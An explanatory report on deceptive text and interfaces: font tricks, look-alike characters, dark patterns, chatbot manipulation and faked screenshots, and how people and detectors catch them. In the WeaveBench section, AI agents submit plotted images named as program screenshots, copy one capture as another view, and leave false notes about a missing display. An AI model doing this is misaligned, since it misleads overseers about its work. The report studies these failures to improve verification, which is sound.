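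Some designers use this kind of mismatch to keep writing out of AI training data. *This free anti-AI font was designed to fool the bots* (Foley, 2026) describes Sans AI, a font that looks like the typewriter face Courier but whose text turns into nonsense when a program collects it. The makers of ShieldFont want to go further and pollute the training data of companies that take text without permission, according to *This free font "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026). Fonts like these can make a page useless to people with screen readers unless the designer also supplies the real text in a form the software can read.

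### Whether people can see a substitution

How alike two characters look depends on the font. Nemecek and colleagues compared 21 pairs of letters that share a name and a similar shape across the Latin, Cyrillic and Greek alphabets. Among the three tested fonts that contained every pair, 19% of the pairs were identical in one font and 52% in another. If a font lacks a character, the software may substitute one from another font, which can look out of place, or show an empty box.

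What readers see also depends on the software that draws the text. Letters in an Arabic word join up, and an invisible character placed between two of them leaves the join intact in some software but breaks it with certain fonts in other software. When the join breaks, readers can see that the word has changed shape.

Nemecek and colleagues say that they ran no study with people. They measured how much the ink of two drawings differed, on a scale where 0 means identical, and chose to count a difference of up to 0.02 as invisible. Li, Eichler and colleagues argue from the properties of the characters, since a character that draws nothing should leave the visible text unchanged. Alexander and colleagues call their small changes unnoticeable, but some of the look-alikes they show for the digit 7 are plainly different from it.

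The size of a visual difference does not reliably predict whether people will notice it. A reader in a hurry may miss a letter with a slightly wrong shape but spot a space that is slightly too wide in a column of figures. If a font draws and spaces two characters identically, readers cannot see a difference, so no study is needed. Otherwise, finding out what people notice requires showing them the text in the font and size that the audience will see.

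### Comparing the codes with the picture

A checker has to render the text with the document's own fonts and read the resulting image to find out what a sighted reader will see. Tritium found that the strongest AI agents could already do this when the character codes in a contract were complete nonsense: they rendered the page, ran text recognition on it and recovered the words. But when the codes formed plausible English, the agents usually answered from the codes. The team suspects that agents skip rendering, which takes more computation, unless something looks wrong. Developers should have their software render every page by default, because plausible false text doesn't look wrong.

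Testing the font takes less work. Tritium's program draws 80 letters and digits in the document's font, runs text recognition on them and counts the errors. The font's accuracy is 1 − e/80, where e is the number of errors. If a font swaps the capital letters M and D but is otherwise normal, the program should find two errors, for an accuracy of 1 − 2/80 = 0.975. The program warns about any font that scores below 1. Google's Noto font passed, but an ornate font might fail only because the recognition software misreads its letters. The check covers only English letters and digits.

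A picture alone won't reveal look-alike or invisible characters, because the words in it look normal. The checker has to compare the text in the picture with the character codes. If the picture shows "pay" but one of the codes is Cyrillic, the two won't match. To help find such cases, Unicode publishes a list of look-alikes and a procedure that converts them to a shared form. Routine clean-up is not enough. In the study by Nemecek and colleagues, a common method called NFKC left 93% of the look-alike pairs from different alphabets distinct, because it treats them as separate letters.

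Deleting every unusual character would damage legitimate text. In 22 of the 40 language varieties that Nemecek and colleagues studied, the sample text already contained some of the invisible characters, and the Persian sample had 1,739 of one kind. An English report that gives a Russian name in Cyrillic also has a good reason to mix alphabets. A checker should show people the mismatches and let them decide which are errors. It should also give the model the rendered page at several sizes, because an image can contain a second text in its shading even when the page's character codes and fonts match what readers see.

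## Dark patterns in interfaces that models build and use

A dark pattern is an interface design that leads people to do or accept something they did not intend. Models may now build such designs when they write code for shops and sign-up forms, and encounter them when they click through other companies' websites as agents for a user. Most dark patterns work without disguised text like the contract fonts in the last section. People can pay for something they didn't want even when every word on the page is true and readable.

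### How the main patterns work

Hidden costs, such as service fees, appear late in a purchase, after the shopper has chosen a product and typed in an address. Starting again elsewhere may then seem more trouble than paying the fee. Preselection relies on people leaving settings alone. If the box for travel insurance starts out ticked, the shopper buys the insurance unless they untick it.

Uneven button emphasis, such as a large, bright "Accept" beside a small, grey "Decline", exploits people's habit of treating the most prominent button as the normal next step. False urgency pushes people to decide before they have compared prices, for example with a countdown that restarts whenever the page reloads. With obstructed cancellation, subscribing takes one click but stopping takes several screens or a phone call, so some people give up and keep paying.

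Code can do all of this while working as specified. Suppose a developer asks a model for a checkout page with optional insurance, and the model writes a checkbox that starts out ticked. Without the word "checked" in the code, the box would start out empty and be harmless. Clicking the box unticks it and changes the total, and the shop charges the amount shown. The developer's tests pass because each one checks what happens after a click, but the shoppers who are harmed are those who never click.

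Whether a pre-ticked box does harm depends partly on what the box is for. One that saves the shopper's basket for next time does no harm. A checker therefore has to predict what shoppers will do with the page, and it can't do that from the code alone.

### How the law judges them

Under both US and EU law, an interface can be illegal because of its effect on people, even if its code works. In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against deceptive business practices. The FTC asks whether a practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It judges the net impression that the whole page leaves, so a true sentence in small print doesn't make up for misleading large print. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, so it can act even when a model wrote the page and nobody asked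 for a deceptive design.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It applies to services such as marketplaces and social networks, but not to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. A shop that sells only its own goods is subject mainly to those older laws.

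In July 2025, a US appeals court struck down an FTC rule that would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. The court found that the agency had skipped a procedural step, and its ruling left the general ban on deception in place. Two months later, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

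### What models build when nobody asks for a trick

In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four models write parts of online shops, such as a search panel, a basket and a form for cancelling a membership. In the first of two studies, each model wrote 15 kinds of component six times under each of three sets of instructions, for 1,080 components in total. People trained in interaction design then labeled the components, and the team counted a deceptive design only if at least two labelers agreed on it.

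The study found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of the components and two or more in 30.6%. All 72 banners advertising deals had at least one, as did 95.8% of the membership sign-up forms, but only 5.6% of the search panels did. Among the models, DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, at 46.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 60.7%.

The share of components containing a deceptive design also depended on the prompt. It was 52.5% when the prompt stated no priority and 68.3% when it listed nine business goals, such as larger orders and more time on the site. None of these goals mentions deception, and any shop manager might include them in a prompt. Listing seven rules of good usability lowered the share to 46.7%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

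The second study added 216 components, which brought the total to 1,296, and tried three prompts meant to prevent deception. It used only two of the models and six kinds of component, so the team compared the results with the matching part of the first study:

| Instructions in the prompt | Components with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| No stated priority | 54.2% |
| Usability rules | 56.9% |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative design | 48.6% |
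| Six rules describing what counts as deceptive | 45.8% |
| Twelve human values, such as privacy and informed consent | 38.9% |

The prompt about values did best, but the differences across the five rows were not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The improvement also came entirely from Gemini, whose count fell from 22 of 36 components to 11 under the values prompt, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17.

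These percentages measure how often trained designers object to a component, and no shoppers used the components. The most common finding, with 226 instances, was colour chosen to prompt action. The labelers relied partly on explanations that the team had asked the models to write, which might include a phrase such as "create urgency" to describe a red button. Without the explanation, they might have accepted the same button. Another 114 instances involved missing information, often a privacy notice that a complete website might supply elsewhere. Other faults are harder to excuse, such as the 31 components that gave people no way to undo a choice, including baskets from which they couldn't remove anything.

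Testing single components also misses patterns that only emerge across several pages, so the rate for whole websites could be higher. All four models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently. Asking a model to remove dark patterns afterwards is also unreliable. In an earlier study that Chen and colleagues cite, GPT-4o removed the code behind suspected dark patterns in 45% of cases, and sometimes added new ones.

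### Whether an agent's mistakes predict a person's

Testing whether a page misleads people normally requires human participants, which is slow and can be unethical if the page manipulates them. A web agent, a model that reads pages in a browser and chooses where to click, would be a convenient substitute if it fell for the same designs. Two studies compared people and agents on the same tasks, with very different results.

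*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested people and AI agents on websites with dark patterns, using 600 tasks on model-generated sites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Each task, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, could be completed without falling for the pattern. The 200 human participants, who didn't know about the patterns, fell for them in 31.0% of the generated tasks and 33.4% of the real ones. The six agents fell for them in 59.6% to 78.5% of the generated tasks and 55.0% to 71.4% of the real ones. On control versions of the generated tasks, which had no dark patterns, the agents completed nearly all the tasks and never made the unwanted choice.

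*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 live shopping, travel and media websites. The 29 participants thought they were in a study of online shopping, and 25 of them believed the patterns came from the websites. The participants fell for 32.5% of the patterns, about the same share as people did in *DECEPTICON*. But the five agents fell for only 31.7% to 37.6%, which is much closer to the human rate than the agents in *DECEPTICON* were.

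The tables below show how often people and agents fell for each type, with the agents' figures averaged. The first covers the generated tasks in *DECEPTICON*:

| Type of pattern | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking (unrequested costs or add-ons) | 54.5% | 70.5% |
| Obstruction | 44.0% | 94.2% |
| Forced action (an unwanted step that seems compulsory) | 33.8% | 62.4% |
| Misdirection | 23.3% | 55.1% |
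| Urgency | 22.7% | 69.4% |
| Social proof (claims about what other customers do) | 17.7% | 85.6% |

The second covers *SusBench*:

| Type of pattern | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 82.4% | 90.1% |
| Preselection | 55.9% | 74.8% |
| Trick wording | 53.3% | 55.1% |
| Disguised ad | 40.0% | 34.3% |
| Confirm shaming (wording that makes refusal feel bad) | 14.7% | 9.5% |
| Pop-up ad | 13.8% | 15.9% |
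| Fake social proof | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Forced action | 8.3% | 11.6% |
| Uneven button emphasis | 0.0% | 1.0% |

A rank correlation shows how well the two orderings agree. If d is the difference between a type's rank among people and its rank among agents, and n is the number of types, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A value of 1 means identical orderings, and 0 means no relationship. In *SusBench*, the squared differences sum to 10, which gives 1 − 60/720 = 0.92. In *DECEPTICON*, they sum to 30, which gives 1 − 180/210 = 0.14. A designer could use the *SusBench* agents to decide which types to worry about, but the *DECEPTICON* agents would be nearly useless for that.

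The choice of models can't explain why the studies disagree, because both included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Part of the difference may come from the software that connects a model to the browser. Three of the five agents in *SusBench* used a program called Browser Use, as did the least susceptible agent in *DECEPTICON*. But even that agent fell for dark patterns almost twice as often as people did.

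Differences between the tasks are probably a bigger reason. In *DECEPTICON*, people resisted social proof better than any other type, but agents resisted it second worst. Excluding it raises the correlation there from 0.14 to 0.6. Some of the shopping tasks in *DECEPTICON* left a choice open, such as which air fryer is "best", so an agent could take a claim about other customers as evidence. In *SusBench*, the fake social proof promoted offers such as a free trial, next to a button marked "No, thanks". An agent that follows its instructions has no reason to accept an offer the user didn't request.

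In *SusBench*, Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between people and any agent on any single type of dark pattern, but a study with 29 people could miss large differences. On preselection, people failed 55.9% of the time and the agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 86.7% of the time. The participants were also all between 18 and 37, well educated and used to shopping online. Earlier research cited in the paper found that older and less educated people were more susceptible, so an agent that matches these participants could badly underestimate the harm to others.

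Visual steering was the most common fault in generated shop components, but unevenly styled buttons fooled none of the people in *SusBench*, while hidden information fooled most of them. A developer with limited time should probably check for missing fees before bright buttons, although young participants who close pop-ups by reflex don't represent all shoppers.

### Similar failures for different reasons

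People in *SusBench* described dismissing offers without reading them. One said their instinct was to close anything that popped up, even if it was good for them. This reflex protects against pop-ups and guilt-inducing messages, which succeed only if the person clicks to accept. It doesn't help with a preselected box, which the person has to notice and change, and it can backfire on a question with a double negative.

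Agents read the text, but they may trust it too much or reason badly about it. One agent in *DECEPTICON* had to say whether it opposed not letting a website share personal data with other companies. It recognised the double negative as deceptive and worked through it, but still chose "Yes", the answer that allowed sharing. In another task, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed an urgent pop-up for an air fryer, but later took the pop-up as a possible sign of quality and bought that air fryer. With a smaller reasoning budget, it had dismissed the same pop-up as marketing and chosen a different air fryer.

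Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested people and agents on 16 types of dark pattern in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* and drew a similar contrast. They attributed people's failures to mental shortcuts and habit, and agents' failures to blind spots in how agents carry out a procedure. Agents often put finishing the task first even when they noticed a pattern. Having a person watch the agent helped, but it also narrowed the person's attention and increased their mental effort.

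How an agent handles dark patterns also depends on what it receives from the page. In *SusBench*, two agents worked from screenshots alone, while those built on Browser Use also received page elements from the code. The code helped with pop-ups because it revealed close buttons that were hard to see, but it made disguised ads harder to recognize because Browser Use drew a box around the button and left out the small "Advertisement" label above it.

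On pop-ups and disguised ads, the Browser Use agents, which had access to the code, were closer to people than the screenshot agents were, even though the screenshot agents get the same picture as people. People fell for 13.8% of the pop-ups, compared with 34.5% for both screenshot agents and an average of 3.4% for the Browser Use agents. For disguised ads, the figures were 40.0%, 16.1% and 46.4%, in the same order. This may be a coincidence, since the errors seem to have had different causes.

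*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced TrickyArena, a set of four test websites where 14 dark patterns can be switched on or off. When one pattern was on, six agents fell for it 41% of the time on average, and the agents that were better at completing tasks were the most vulnerable. Most agents also became more susceptible when they could use images of the page.

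In *DECEPTICON*, the share of dark patterns that worked on the Qwen2.5-VL models rose from around 40% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the smallest model completed only 11.7% of the tasks and may often have failed before a pattern could affect it. But the share that worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash also rose with more reasoning, from under 40% to 71.2%, while the share for OpenAI's o3 changed little. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and an agent's resemblance to people would have to be measured again for each new model.

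Warning the agents helped only partly. Cuvin and colleagues gave four agents definitions and examples of dark patterns, which lowered their failure rates by 12 percentage points on average. Telling the agents which kind of pattern was on the site, and how to avoid it, lowered the rates by about 29 points, but the agents still fell for 39% to 50% of the patterns. In TrickyArena, Ersoy and colleagues found that step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular pattern worked best, but reduced susceptibility by only about 32% on average.

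### Asking a model to find the patterns

A model could be good at auditing an interface for dark patterns but bad at avoiding them as an agent trying to buy something. When Cuvin and colleagues asked four models to identify dark patterns, each found the pattern at some point in 63% to 73% of the tasks. GPT-4o had the highest rate, but it also fell for dark patterns most often when acting as an agent. A model's clicks as an agent are therefore poor evidence of what it can recognise.

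Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) tried a more realistic audit in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*. California law lets residents request the personal data that companies hold about them. The team studied how 456 data brokers, companies that trade in such data, handle these requests on their websites. On 100 of the sites, a person went through the request process up to the point of submission, and annotators marked the dark patterns. An agent running on GPT-5 then followed the same steps and judged whether each of eight patterns was present.

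Given only definitions, the agent was 70.8% accurate. Its published error rates imply that the annotators had marked a pattern as present in about 37% of cases, so even an auditor that never reported anything would have been about 63% accurate. Telling the agent to act as a regulatory auditor made it report more patterns, many of them wrongly, and its accuracy fell to 63.6%.

Worked examples raised accuracy to 83.5%, and examples with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 86.7%. With the step-by-step examples, 88.0% of the patterns the agent reported were correct, and it found 74.4% of those the annotators had marked. The team drew many of the examples from the same 100 sites, with identifying details removed, so the agent might do worse on websites unlike them.

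The agent was best at detecting patterns that it could see on one screen. It found every case in which a distracting element competed with the one the user needed, and 90.9% of the unnecessary steps, but only 40.5% of the cases of hidden information. Judging from the published scores, the annotators found hidden information on about 45% of the sites and the agent reported it on about 21%, so a regulator who relied on the agent would have underestimated how common the problem was by about half.

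The agent misses patterns that are hidden or spread over several screens, perhaps because it never opens the collapsed section or follows the faint link that contains the instructions. Another likely reason is that when information is missing, the agent has nothing on the page to point to, so it has to know what should have been there.

Other patterns become visible only when someone compares pages. For example, a privacy policy might say that people can request their data by email, while the contact page gives no address and a form three screens later accepts only requests to stop the sale of data. Sun and colleagues suspect that the agent has lost or compressed its record of the first page by the time it reaches the last, although they didn't test this directly. They suggest that an agent should open every collapsed section, keep a structured list of the promises on each page, and judge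 the process only at the end.

The scores also leave out sites where the agent got stuck. It completed the process on 87% of the 100 annotated sites and 79% of the others. The team treated a failure to find the request form as a technical failure, but the company may have hidden the form, so the audit could exclude some of the worst sites.

Even a perfect score would show only that the agent agrees with annotators, who know the definitions and are looking for violations. The annotators didn't always agree with each other. On their first 20 sites, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.74 after they had discussed the difficult cases. Whether ordinary people would give up on their requests is a separate question, and this audit didn't ask it. (Nor do models that predict how attractive or usable people find an interface settle it, since a smooth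 checkout can hide a fee.)

### When people don't notice, or don't mind

A chatbot can steer people through conversation alone, by flattering them, recommending a product without giving a reason, or asking questions to keep them talking. DarkBench, a benchmark by Kran and colleagues, tests chatbots for six such behaviours, including sycophancy and favouring particular brands. Another model judges the replies, so the scores don't show whether users notice these behaviours.

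In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) put that question to 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. For each of 11 kinds of manipulation, participants read a manipulative reply and a neutral reply to the same request, without knowing that one was meant to be manipulative. The interviewer asked whether anything in the replies felt manipulative or deceptive, and which reply they preferred.

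Nearly everyone noticed the crudest cases. Of the 34 people, 31 objected when a chatbot playing a Disney princess turned sexual with a 14-year-old, and 31 noticed unrequested product links in an answer about bedroom lighting. But only 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 19 noticed a reply padded to prolong the conversation. People expect a chatbot to be polite and thorough, so they see flattery as good manners and padding as effort.

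Participants probably noticed more manipulation than they would have in ordinary use. Unlike ordinary users, they had a neutral reply to compare with each manipulative one and were repeatedly asked about manipulation, which must have made them more alert.

By the team's count, people noticed the manipulation and liked it anyway in 57 of the 374 comparisons. One participant described a chatbot's flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Others found product links convenient, or were happy to get the contents of a paywalled article.

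These preferences deserve some respect. An adult who enjoys a compliment they know is empty has not formed a false belief, and a checker that flags every friendly remark would be tiresome. This reasoning does not apply when the person would object if they understood what was happening. In one scenario, a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. A participant first found this heart-warming, but felt deceived after reading the neutral reply, which advised talking to a doctor.

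That participant's first answer would have counted as approval in any user satisfaction survey, and a model rewarded for such approval could learn to give more praise like it. Complaints are also a poor measure of harm, because a shopper who never sees the ticked box doesn't complain about it. To find out whether a design or a reply misleads, a tester has to check what people believed and did, then tell them what happened and ask whether they would still make the same choice.

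## Screenshots that pass for something they are not

A picture of a screen can mislead people about who runs a page or whether an event ever happened. This deception is more basic than that of dark patterns, which steer people on websites that really belong to the companies named on them. People tend to treat a screenshot as a record that someone opened a page or sent a message, but the same image can exist without the event.

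This section covers three kinds of false screen: a faithful copy of a bank's login page that a scammer puts on another site, an invented chat message or post, and an image that an AI agent submits as proof of work it never did.

### Why a screenshot persuades

Trusting screenshots is often reasonable. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) describes how people screenshot posts they expect the author to delete. The British Royal Family's Twitter account once misnamed Princess Eugenie's fiancé. Its staff deleted the post and published a corrected one, but screenshots of the mistake survived.

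*Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution* (2024) points out that a screenshot has no link back to the original post, so nobody can confirm the author from the image. Zaki and colleagues give the example of Natalia Solenkova, a Florida doctor. People harassed her online over a fabricated post in which she appeared to say that she wouldn't regret a COVID-19 vaccine even if it killed her.

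In *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?*, Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues tested how strong this trust is. Across two surveys, they asked 1,200 people to imagine being jurors at a governor's bribery trial where the main evidence was a screenshot of a chat. In the first survey, 100 of them heard the defence say only that the screenshot was fake. Of these, 66 still thought the governor had probably or definitely taken the bribe, and 5 thought the opposite. Yet about 70% of all participants said they had faked a screenshot or could do so.

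Another 100 people got to edit the messages themselves with a forgery tool. Only 13 of them believed the accusation, 34 rejected it and the rest were undecided. They already knew that screenshots could be faked, but trying the tool seems to have made that feel relevant to this one. The difference may be exaggerated, because a bare denial sounds suspicious in court. The trial was invented, so there was no correct answer, and the survey measured how much a screenshot persuades people rather than how well they spot fakes.

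### Copied pages

*PHISHGEN* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on what makes people accept a copied login page as the real one. The study showed 61 people imitations of login pages from Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and Wells Fargo, each next to the real page. Participants rated how similar the two looked on a scale from 1 to 5 and picked reasons for their ratings. Across 570 ratings, they cited style, such as colour and font, 464 times and layout 459 times. A missing or broken logo came third.

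The average rating was only 2.02, so most of these reasons are about weak copies. Participants also saw the real page beside the imitation, unlike someone who follows a link in an email, and nobody asked them whether a page was genuine. The ratings show what people notice when they compare two pages, which may differ from what they notice when they are about to type a password.

Detectors often use fewer cues. Phishpedia, the detector Ji and colleagues tried, looks for a logo in the screenshot and matches it against a list of known brands. It flagged 15.5% of the imitations. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that it had reached 99.2% accuracy on more than 30,000 pages in its developers' own test. Many of the imitations had no logo it could match. Some of those would have fooled nobody, so the 15.5% figure probably understates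 the detector's ability. But a page can have a familiar layout and colours without a recognisable logo.

*PhishSnap* (Minhaz, Meem and Hossain, 2025) uses layout instead. It converts the page to greyscale, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and reduces its coarse pattern to 64 ones and zeros. It then counts how many differ from the stored pattern of a real login page. The method was 79% accurate, but it discards colour, which is part of the style that people cited most often. Shaikh trained a network on layout, colours, logos and login forms and reported 92% accuracy, although the published error rates imply about 91%.

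| | Layout | Colour | Logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes, less often |
| Phishpedia | No | No | Yes |
| PhishSnap | Yes, coarsely | No | Only as part of the layout |
| Shaikh's network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A detector that used the same cues as people would better predict which pages they will accept. It still couldn't identify the false ones, because a perfect copy looks exactly like the original and differs only in its address. VisualPhishNet, another system that Shaikh describes, therefore flags a page only if it resembles a protected brand's page and is not on that brand's own domain. A person has to make the same two judgements, and look-alike characters in the address can make a false domain seem to be the brand's own.

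### Invented posts and messages

An invented post is harder to check because the image usually comes without a link. Few studies directly test how well people recognise fabricated chats and posts, and most of the evidence comes from other kinds of image.

*Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OmniFake, a collection of 98,592 images paired with text from Reddit and news outlets. Eight master's students sorted 600 randomly chosen pairs into five classes: real, misleading but made by people, altered image, altered text, or a mixture of alterations. They were right 40.00% of the time.

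That is twice the 20% expected from random guessing, but answering "real" every time might have scored higher. About half of OmniFake is real, so that strategy would have scored about 50% if the sample had the same mix. The score also doesn't measure how often the students were fooled, because a student who recognised a pair as fake but chose the wrong kind of fake got no credit, and the students often confused the fake classes with each other. The collection consists mostly of ordinary pictures with headlines rather than screenshots, so we can't use the audit to estimate how many people would believe an invented chat.

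*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested whether 136 people could tell real pictures from AI-generated ones, using the kinds of pictures submitted in consumer disputes. They were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only 48.5% and 51.0% on images from the two best generators, which is no better than chance. Nine of the ten image categories were photographs of things like damaged cars and spoiled food. The tenth was receipts and lists, which are closer to screenshots.

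*Outer Limits* (2026) describes an experiment that addresses the question more directly. A browser extension replaced the title, text, image and comments of real Reddit posts but left the address and the rest of the page unchanged. The researchers warned some participants that the posts might be altered. Afterwards, all participants rated whether the content, layout or buttons had seemed different. Unlike the courtroom survey, this design can separate what people notice unprompted from what they notice after a hint.

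Models are poor substitutes for a careful person at spotting these fakes. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 specialised detectors and three vision-language models on 20,000 images full of text, about 80% of them pictures of screens. No method exceeded 80% accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro Preview accepted 45% of the fakes as real, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 49% and GPT-5.4 accepted 62%, although all three correctly identified at least 93% of the real images. Tan and colleagues found the same bias towards "real" in four other models, which never called a real photograph fake but caught only 5.9% of the images from one of the best generators.

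Text itself seems to make fake images harder to detect. When Zhang and colleagues used the same image generator for both, GPT-5.4's detection rate was 55.5 percentage points lower for text-heavy images than for scenes without text. According to *TextRich* (2026), earlier generators garbled words, which made their fake screens easy to recognise.

Looking for flaws also fails when there are none. In an example from *So-Fake* (2025), a model accepted a tampered screenshot of a post by Mark Zuckerberg because the layout was typical and it found no seams or mismatched fonts, though another part of the system did find the altered area. But if someone changes the words on a page before taking the screenshot, the browser draws the false words in the right font and leaves no seams. Someone would then have to check whether the post ever existed, which can't be determined from the pixels.

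### Three pictures from a program that never opened

AI agents now also produce screenshots as evidence that they have done a job. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 114 tasks on a Linux desktop that required both typed commands and graphical applications. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to load an astronomical image in the viewer DS9, apply three brightness scales and take a screenshot of the viewer with each one.

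When DS9 failed to start, the agent read the data file with a plotting library, drew the image at three brightness settings and saved the results under the expected names, such as "view_ds9_log.png". It reasoned that such output "is acceptable when the visualisation itself is the deliverable".

The instructions did make an exception of that kind for tasks that ask for a chart. But this task asked for screenshots of DS9, and the instructions banned using a plotting library to imitate a screenshot of a program. An agent that couldn't capture an image was supposed to leave a short note explaining why and accept the lost points. The judge model, which scored the work in place of a human rater, gave the whole trial zero.

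A person who received the three files would have believed that DS9 had opened the data and displayed it at three settings. They might then have told a colleague that the viewer worked on that computer, and nobody would have looked into the display error. Someone who knew the program would probably have noticed that the images lacked DS9's menu bar, information panel and tools, but someone who had never used it would have had little reason to question them.

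The pictures may well have been accurate, since the agent drew them from the real data, and they might have been good enough for a person who only wanted to see the object. But the task also asked for evidence that DS9 had run, and it had not. The same three images would have been honest under the name "plot_log.png", with a note that DS9 wouldn't start, because the falsehood was in what the file name and the request led the viewer to assume.

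Pictures drawn to replace screenshots accounted for 17.6% of 1,735 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of the tasks when a judge saw only the finished files, but only 33.3% when the judge could also read the record of the agent's actions. Other shortcuts, such as made-up measurements, contributed to that drop. The judge was also GPT-5.5, although one of the researchers spot-checked its verdicts. Scoring only the finished files gives an agent a reason to fake something convincingly rather than admit it is missing. Rewards based on people's reactions have the same problem.

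### What will a viewer infer?

The DS9 case suggests testing any image of a screen by asking which source and event a viewer will infer from it, and whether that inference is true. This is more useful than asking whether the image is "real", because a genuine screenshot can still mislead. In another WeaveBench task, for example, GPT-5.5 had to capture a circuit board from several angles. It took one genuine screenshot from above, then copied the file and named the copy after a different view.

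| Image | What a viewer is likely to infer | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of the Royal Family's deleted post | The account published this | Yes |
| Copied login page | The bank runs this page | No |
| Invented post by the Florida doctor | She wrote this | No |
| Plots named after DS9 | DS9 opened and displayed the data | No |
| Copied view of the circuit board | The agent captured a second angle | No |

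Whether a fake screenshot misleads people can depend on who sees it. During a worldwide computer outage in July 2024, a fake Southwest Airlines post spread on Twitter as a joke about the airline's old computers. Zaki and colleagues note that readers who knew about the outage could recognise the satire, while others might think the post was real. Training a model to make such images therefore has to account for people who will see them later, without the conversation that made them funny.

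### What labels and provenance records add

A visible label, such as "satire" or "plotted from the data file", can correct a viewer's mistaken inference about an image, but anyone who reposts the image can crop the label out. Labels can also be false. On the circuit-board task, Gemini 3.1 Pro left 11 notes saying that it had skipped the screenshots because there was no display, but there was a display, and Claude Opus 4.7 had used it for 16 captures.

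A provenance record describes where a file came from and what has happened to it since. Content Credentials, a system based on the C2PA standard, attach a digitally signed record to an image so that tampering with the record can be detected. Tan and colleagues recommend combining these credentials with trained human reviewers and screening by models, but they didn't test how well that works. A screenshot of a signed image is a new file without the record, and many websites remove the record when people upload images. Most genuine images also lack credentials, so a missing record is only weak evidence that an image is fake.

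A valid record may show that a particular computer captured a screen at a particular time, but an authentic capture can still show a false post if a browser extension rewrote the page first, as in *Outer Limits*.

Records of the message itself are stronger evidence. In 2016, someone leaked about 58,000 emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and the campaign said they had been doctored. Mail servers had signed the messages automatically to combat spam, and Reitinger and colleagues recount how researchers used those signatures to show that the emails were unaltered. Signal and WhatsApp deliberately leave no signature that an outsider can check, which protects dissidents but also means that outsiders cannot use one to verify a screenshot of a chat. For public posts, a checker can search the live web and web archives. Finding the post confirms that it is real, but a post may be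 missing because its author deleted it before an archive saved a copy.

Agents are the easiest case, because the developer controls the computer they work on. WeaveBench recommends asking for evidence of where each file came from, as well as checking that it exists. For example, the system could store a digital fingerprint of every capture and compare it with the files the agent submits. The DS9 plots would match no capture, and the two circuit-board views would match the same one. The system would have to cover every way of taking a screenshot, since GPT-5.5 used a typed command for this 2.2 times as often as the provided tool.

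Fingerprints would not catch every misleading screenshot. In a puzzle-game task, Claude Opus 4.7 found the solution, but the game closed its window before the agent took the required screenshots. The agent captured the desktop anyway and submitted the images as screenshots of the solved game. Their fingerprints would have matched the record, so a person or model would still have had to open the images to check whether they showed the game.

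## Models that predict users' ratings of an interface

Before releasing an app or a web page, a company may ask people how clear, trustworthy, easy to use or attractive it looks. Recruiting them takes time and money, so designers would like a model to predict the answers from a screenshot. The model may predict a rating, such as 6 out of 7 for clarity, or which of two designs people will prefer. Either way, it predicts people's opinions, which can be favorable even when a page misleads them.

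### What 500 people and three models thought of the same screens

Luera, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM as a UI Judge*, collected 30 interfaces, including landing pages, digital receipts and catalogues. Professional designers made 24 of them, and the team made the other six, which it later dropped. Five hundred people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, rated the interfaces on nine statements, such as "The UI appears trustworthy", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). After the team removed hasty, incomplete and duplicate responses, 9,296 remained, or about 387 for each of the 24 interfaces.

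Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3.2 11B then rated the same screenshots in the role of an average user. Each model rated every interface ten times, and the team used the median.

The overall averages were close, at 6.10 for people, 6.08 for Claude, 5.98 for Llama and 5.75 for GPT-4o. But people's averages for the nine statements ranged only from 5.81 to 6.34. A program that always answered 6 would miss them by a mean of 0.21 points, compared with 0.30 for Claude, 0.35 for GPT-4o and 0.38 for Llama.

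It is more useful to know whether a model puts the interfaces in the same order as people do. These are the results for Claude (guessing would get 50% of the pairs right):

| Quality | People's average | Claude's average | Correlation across interfaces | Pairs on which Claude agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 5.82 | 5.10 | 0.85 | 78% |
| Beauty | 5.92 | 5.87 | 0.62 | 69% |
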